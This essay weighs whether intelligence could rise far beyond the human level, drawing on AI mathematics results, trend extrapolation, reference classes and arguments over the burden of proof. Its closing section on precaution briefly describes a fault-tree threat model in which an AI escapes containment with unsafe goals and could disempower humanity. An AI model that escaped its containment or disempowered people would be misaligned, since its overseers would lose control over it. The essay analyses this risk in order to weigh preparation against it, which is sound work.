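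An unreleased OpenAI model has produced hundreds of manuscripts, which are harder to judge than scores on FrontierMath. Many come with proofs in Lean, which a computer can check. Such a check is very strong evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the title. Specialists have to read any manuscript without a Lean proof, which can take months if the argument is long. The number of manuscripts is therefore a poor measure of how much the model has added to mathematics.

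Speed alone could produce correct proofs. In 2016 three computer scientists used a computer to prove that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in two colours gives the same colour to some three numbers with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. The proof took up 200 terabytes, too much for any person to write or read, but the computer had only worked through a huge number of cases by a method that people designed.

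The Jacobian conjecture seems a better candidate for a difference of kind, because mathematicians failed to settle it for 87 years before an AI disproved it. But 87 years is less work than it sounds. Suppose that at any time 50 mathematicians were giving it a tenth of their working year. That adds up to

$$50 \times 0.1 \times 87 = 435\ \text{years of work}.$$

Ten thousand copies of a model, each working ten times as fast as a person, would put in the same effort in about a day and a half. Most mathematicians also believed the conjecture and were trying to prove it, so fewer of those years went into looking for a counterexample.

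The machine would show a difference in kind only if it used ideas that mathematicians would have missed however fast they worked, or couldn't follow even when explained. Tao understood the disproof with some help, which counts against the second possibility in this case. The first is much harder to rule out. Speed would be a less plausible explanation if AI systems began to settle problems on which mathematicians had spent tens of thousands of person-years, using short proofs that relied on new concepts. The results up to December 2026 don't force the conclusion that the difference is one of kind, but they do show that human mathematicians had left a lot of room for improvement, including on some problems they had thought about for generations.

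### Where experiments set the pace

In most of science and engineering, thinking takes up only part of the time. Suppose a new drug takes three years of thinking and seven years of laboratory work and trials. A mind that thought infinitely fast would still need seven years instead of ten, so the project would go only about 1.4 times as fast. Grace expects science would speed up dramatically only where thinking was the main delay, and she gives medicine as an example of a field where it isn't.

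This calculation assumes that the smarter mind runs the same experiments. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so companies test ten on average to get one that works. A mind that understood the biology well enough to choose drugs that succeed one time in three would need to test only three. Each trial would take just as long, but running fewer would save most of the money, and could save decades for a company that can afford only a few trials at once. Any mind would need some minimum number of experiments, since each supplies limited information, but a 90% failure rate suggests that drug developers run far more than that.

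Sometimes a prediction can replace an experiment. Finding a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, and AlphaFold often predicts it in minutes. But AlphaFold learned from well over a hundred thousand shapes that experimenters had worked out over about fifty years. Where nobody has collected data like that, a more intelligent system would first have to collect them, and how fast it could do so would be limited by how fast cells grow and machines can be built.

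Engineering tasks also vary in how much they reward intelligence. Commercial silicon solar panels turn somewhat more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, and physics limits a simple silicon cell to roughly 30%, so nobody will make one five times as efficient as today's. A cleverer designer could switch to cells with several layers, which have a higher limit, or find a way to make panels so cheaply that efficiency hardly mattered. The designer would still have to build a factory and leave some panels out in the weather for years to see how long they last.

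## Where the burden of proof lies

Go programs showed how far play could improve beyond the best human players, but nobody has a similar measurement for intelligence as a whole. Premise 4 of the default argument instead assumes that we should expect an observed relation to hold some way beyond the observed range if we know of no reason for it to stop. Kelly (2017) thinks people who reason this way assume what they need to show. He asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?", and suggests that the limit might also be a short distance above us.

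Kelly points out that every physical quantity we know of, such as temperature or speed, has a limit, and he infers that intelligence has one too. It probably does, but that limit could be far above human intelligence. Nothing travels faster than light, which is about 25 million times faster than the best sprinter. Someone in 1800 who knew that speed had a limit could not have concluded from this that no machine would ever outrun a horse.

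The lack of evidence for a ceiling is good evidence against one in games, but much weaker evidence elsewhere, because a ceiling would have been easier to notice in games. A ceiling at the human level in Go would have been obvious, because programs would have caught up with the best players and then stopped improving. In most other subjects, people write the questions and mark the answers, so scores stop at 100% even if ability keeps rising. We couldn't have found a ceiling above us in biology either, since no primate has a larger brain than ours.

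### When a trend can be extended

It is safer to extend a trend that has held over a wide range than one that has held over a narrow range. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for cases where you know only how long something has lasted. Suppose you are equally likely to be observing it at any point in its total span. Then there is a 50% chance that you are in the first half, with at least as much still to come. More generally, if it has lasted for $x$, the chance that it will last for at least another $y$ is

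$$\frac{x}{x+y}.$$

We can apply Gott's rule to factors of ten instead of years. The scaling law for compute held over eight factors of ten, so the chance that it holds for one more is 8/9, and for another eight it is 1/2. Primate brains range from about 2 grams in a mouse lemur to about 1,400 grams in a person, which is a little under three factors of ten. The chance that the primate trend holds for another factor of ten would be about 3/4.

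These figures are only a starting point. The rule assumes we are observing from a random position, but we have the largest brains of any primate, which puts us at the end of the range. A trend can also hold perfectly and still yield little improvement, as when ten times the compute reduces a model's error by a few per cent.

It also helps to know what causes the trend. Around 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues noticed that the world's population had been growing faster and faster. Thorstad recounts that their model, if extended, gave an infinite population in 2026. The acceleration had a sensible explanation, which the economist Michael Kremer later put into equations. More people made more discoveries, which supported still more people. Then people began to choose smaller families, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier population figures. The population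 is now a little over eight billion, and the projections that Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Researchers don't agree on why larger brains do better, or why language models improve so regularly as they get larger. We therefore can't say in advance what would end either trend, which is a reason to extrapolate from them cautiously.

Growth that eventually levels off can look exactly like growth that doesn't. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard equation for an S-curve, in which a quantity $A$ grows towards a ceiling $K$:

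$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right).$$

At 1% of the ceiling, $A$ grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling. If you can measure the growth rate to within 5% and see no slowing, the ceiling is at least 20 times the current level. But you can't tell from this whether it is 20 times or a million times the current level. We can't even do this calculation for intelligence, because there is no agreed unit for measuring $A$.

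We can know that many trends bend without knowing when a particular one will. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes failed forecasts of both continued growth and levelling off. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has probably fitted more S-curves than anyone, expected internet use to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now about 92% and still rising.

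Modis has argued for years with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who believes that each technology levels off but another takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Modis thinks the whole sequence may be the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil says they disagree only about how long progress will take to level off. If so, more data from the middle of the curve won't settle the argument.

### Choosing the past cases

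When people can't extend a trend directly, they often compare the new case with a reference class, a set of past cases that seem similar. The two sides in this debate choose different reference classes.

| Reference class | What it suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that passed animals in strength and speed | Biology's best is nowhere near the limit | Moving things may be simpler than thinking |
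| Tasks on which computers passed people | Progress does not pause at the human level | People tend to list the tasks that computers have already mastered |
| Technologies whose growth levelled off | Growth ends sooner or later | It can end far above the human level |
| Fields where ideas became harder to find | Each gain costs more than the last | Higher costs slow progress without setting a limit |

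Some margins in the first class are enormous. A cheetah reaches about 30 metres a second, while the Parker Solar Probe has passed the Sun at more than 190,000. But those margins belong to many different specialised machines, so the comparison is stronger evidence that machines will collectively outdo human thought than that a single mind will do everything better.

Computers passed the human level at arithmetic, chess and Go without pausing there. A fair list of tasks would also include ones where progress might have paused near that level. Forecasting political events is a possible example, since the best systems have only recently matched the best people.

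Airliners are the clearest case of a technology that levelled off. A Boeing 707 in the late 1950s flew about as fast as airliners do today, because flying much faster uses too much fuel. Anyone who extended the trend in speed from the Wright brothers to the 707 would have been badly wrong about the next sixty years. But today's speed is still about eight times that of the fastest birds in level flight, so airliners belong in the first class as well as the third.

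Thorstad uses drug development to illustrate how ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years, or grow by about 5.5% a year, to keep progress steady. That is expensive, but it can go on for a long time. For example, Thorstad reports that the number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling between 1971 and 2014, even though research productivity fell eighteenfold.

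The answer depends largely on the choice of class. Suppose the first two classes give a 95% chance that machines will go far beyond us, and the other two give 30%. The combined estimate is 79% if you put three-quarters of the weight on the first pair, and 46% if you put three-quarters on the second. You can't work out which weights to use from the records of aircraft or drug companies. Fisher and Severini conclude that the debate is less about technical facts than about how people think history works.

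However, the classes conflict less than they seem to, because they bear on different questions. The first two concern whether the human level is a natural stopping point for progress, and they suggest that it isn't. The last two concern how long growth lasts and what resources it takes, and they suggest that growth slows and eventually ends. Someone can consistently expect AI to pass us and then level off, as aircraft did. The classes don't show whether it would level off slightly or very far above us.

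### Whether a ceiling just above us would be a coincidence

*Plenty of Room Above Us* describes the human level as "a narrow, accidental, temporary marker created by evolution". If accidents of biology, such as the width of our hips and the properties of our neurons, set our level of intelligence, the argument goes, it would be a strange coincidence for the highest useful level to lie just above it.

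Suppose that beyond some amount of compute, a mind gains almost nothing from having more, and that this ceiling lies somewhere between the compute of one human brain and that of ten billion. The chance that the ceiling is at most ten times the compute of one brain depends on how we spread the probability over that range.

| Assumption | Chance of a ceiling below ten brains |
|---|---|
| Every order of magnitude is equally likely | 1 in 10 |
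| Every amount of compute is equally likely | About 1 in a billion |
| Half the probability goes below ten brains, and the rest is spread evenly over all ten orders of magnitude | 55% |

The first answer is one in ten because the range from one brain to ten billion spans ten orders of magnitude, and only one of them is near the human level. The second comes from dividing the nine units between one brain and ten by the ten billion units in the whole range. In the third, half the probability starts near the human level and a tenth of the other half also falls there, for a total of $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$.

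All three calculations are correct, but none of them uses any evidence. The second assumption, though it looks neutral, implies a 90% chance that the ceiling is above a billion brains, and nobody has any reason to be that confident. Spreading the probability evenly over orders of magnitude seems more sensible when we don't know even roughly how large a number is, but the answer then depends on where the range ends. If it ended at a thousand brains, the chance of a nearby ceiling would be one in three.

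Evidence can bring these estimates closer together. Suppose the steady improvement of AI systems is four times as likely if there is no ceiling nearby as if there is one. Someone who began with a 10% probability of a nearby ceiling should then move to about 3%, and someone who began at 55% should move to about 23%. They still disagree, but both now think a nearby ceiling is unlikely. The factor of four is only an illustration, and a critic who thinks tests marked by people couldn't reveal a ceiling would use a number closer to one.

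The third assumption is reasonable only if something connects the ceiling on intelligence to the human level. Evolution could connect them if brains kept growing until extra intelligence stopped being useful, in which case we should expect humans to be just below the ceiling. There is weak evidence against this. Among living people, larger brains are still associated with slightly higher test scores, and scarce food and difficult births could explain why human brains stopped growing.

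AI progress might slow down as it reaches the human level, because people build AI systems, write most of their training text and mark much of their work. If Martians did this instead, progress might slow down at the Martian level. Minds built in other ways might escape this limit.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh asks why the human level should be special, and uses the question against people who predict an intelligence explosion. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review*'s summary of his argument, they often assume that rapid self-improvement begins at about the human level. If that level is an accident, there is no more reason for an explosion to start there than for progress to stop there. The coincidence argument therefore gives us a reason to doubt that intelligence has a limit just above our level, but no reason to expect anything dramatic when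 AI passes us.

### Thorstad's demand for strong evidence

Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with people who predict an intelligence explosion that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. He calls their prediction an extraordinary claim, one that is improbable before we look at the evidence, so it needs extraordinary evidence.

The lower a claim's starting probability, the stronger the evidence we need for it. If a claim starts at one in a thousand, we should give it even odds only after seeing evidence about a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. If it starts at one in three, evidence only twice as likely is enough.

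There are good reasons to start with a low probability for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad notes that growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to make anything a thousand times larger, while in one of Bostrom's models intelligence grows that much in less than 18 months. Ord also shows that growth can shoot towards infinity by a fixed date only if the time each AI needs to build its successor shrinks rapidly towards zero. If building a successor always takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve generations in a year. Progress could still be extremely fast, but it would not shoot towards infinity in the way some models predict.

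None of this is needed for the weaker claim that minds far smarter than ours are possible and that we should expect more resources to lead towards them. Most of Thorstad's objections are about speed, so they don't apply to this claim.

Even people who reject an intelligence explosion often accept the weaker claim that machines could surpass human intelligence. Walsh writes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that he is not predicting that AI will fail to achieve superhuman intelligence. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, says that the singularity is not imminent but that machines will "almost certain[ly]" surpass us eventually. That seems too confident, since Kelly's objections could fail without machines being nearly certain to surpass us.

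Two of Thorstad's points do affect the weaker claim. He criticises Chalmers for relying on a single comparison, between Alan Turing and an average person, to support a rule about all levels of intelligence. One such comparison shows how steep the curve is at one place, and the curve may flatten later. The comparison between chimpanzees and humans has the same weakness, so on its own it provides very little basis for extending the trend.

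Thorstad's other point is that ideas becoming harder to find may not seriously hinder research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", but does hinder research that has to go many orders of magnitude further. So his objection applies to the weaker claim only if another gap like the one between chimpanzees and us would take that much progress. If a few more advances like reinforcement learning would be enough, it hardly applies. If it would take a thousandfold improvement in methods, with each part harder to find than the last, people might never get there even though nothing in physics prevented it.

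Fisher and Severini also place a heavy burden on one side, in their case on people who believe that AGI is coming soon and will transform society. These people have to show that non-biological intelligence is possible, that history follows stable patterns over long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who makes only the weaker claim has to defend the first point but doesn't need exponential growth. Their burden is lighter, but they still need a reason to expect some further progress.

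### Belief and precaution

In a criminal court, the burden of proof is a rule about what to do. A juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still acquit, without having to believe the defendant is innocent, because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. People arguing about AI often confuse what to believe with what to do, and treat "you haven't proved it" as a reason to do nothing.

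Suppose some preparation costs $10 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion if a dangerous superintelligence appeared. It is worth paying for if the chance of that loss is above

$$\frac{10\ \text{billion}}{1{,}000\ \text{billion}} = 1\%.$$

The relevant probability is that of the whole disaster, which is lower than the probability that superintelligence is possible. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) represents the disaster as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace the conditions for an accident. In the model, a catastrophe requires all four of these conditions: superintelligence is possible, people build an AI capable of reaching it, attempts to contain it fail, and its goals are unsafe.

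Suppose that if superintelligence is possible, there is a 10% chance that all the other conditions are met. Someone who thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to be possible then gets a 9% risk, and someone who thinks it is 50% likely gets 5%. Both should pay for the preparation, so their disagreement about the burden of proof doesn't affect this decision. Someone who thinks it is 5% likely gets a 0.5% risk and should not. Preparing can therefore be justified without confidence that superintelligence is possible, as long as the probability isn't too low.

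Some people go further and argue that when the possible loss is extinction, any probability is enough. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is a good reason to believe in God. But the same reasoning works equally well for any disaster somebody can imagine. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) acknowledges the comparison, but it describes an argument for preparing that does not depend on a tiny probability. Making a superintelligence safe may take decades, so people might have to start work decades before one arrives.

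Thorstad thinks this case becomes harder to make without an explosion. If machines improve slowly, people have time to react, and several rival systems may keep one another in check. If the machines are also less powerful, somebody has to explain in detail how they could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. And if they are a long way off, today's safety research may be useless by the time they arrive, just as methods designed for the rule-based programs of the 1980s would be useless for neural networks. It might then be better to leave the problem to later generations, who will know more and have more money.

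The first two points are still reasonable objections to specific disaster stories. The third has weakened since he published it in 2024, because AI systems have improved so quickly that it is risky to assume there will be several generations to spare. But he is right that preparation has to be useful as well as affordable, since a high chance of superintelligence doesn't justify spending money on a safety method that won't work.

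Treating the default as a certainty also has a drawback. Fisher and Severini warn that governments and companies that think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it before their rivals do, which makes it more likely to arrive. A company that considers smarter-than-human AI inevitable may think that waiting for better safety tests only lets somebody else go first, while one that gives it a 60% chance can still decide to wait.
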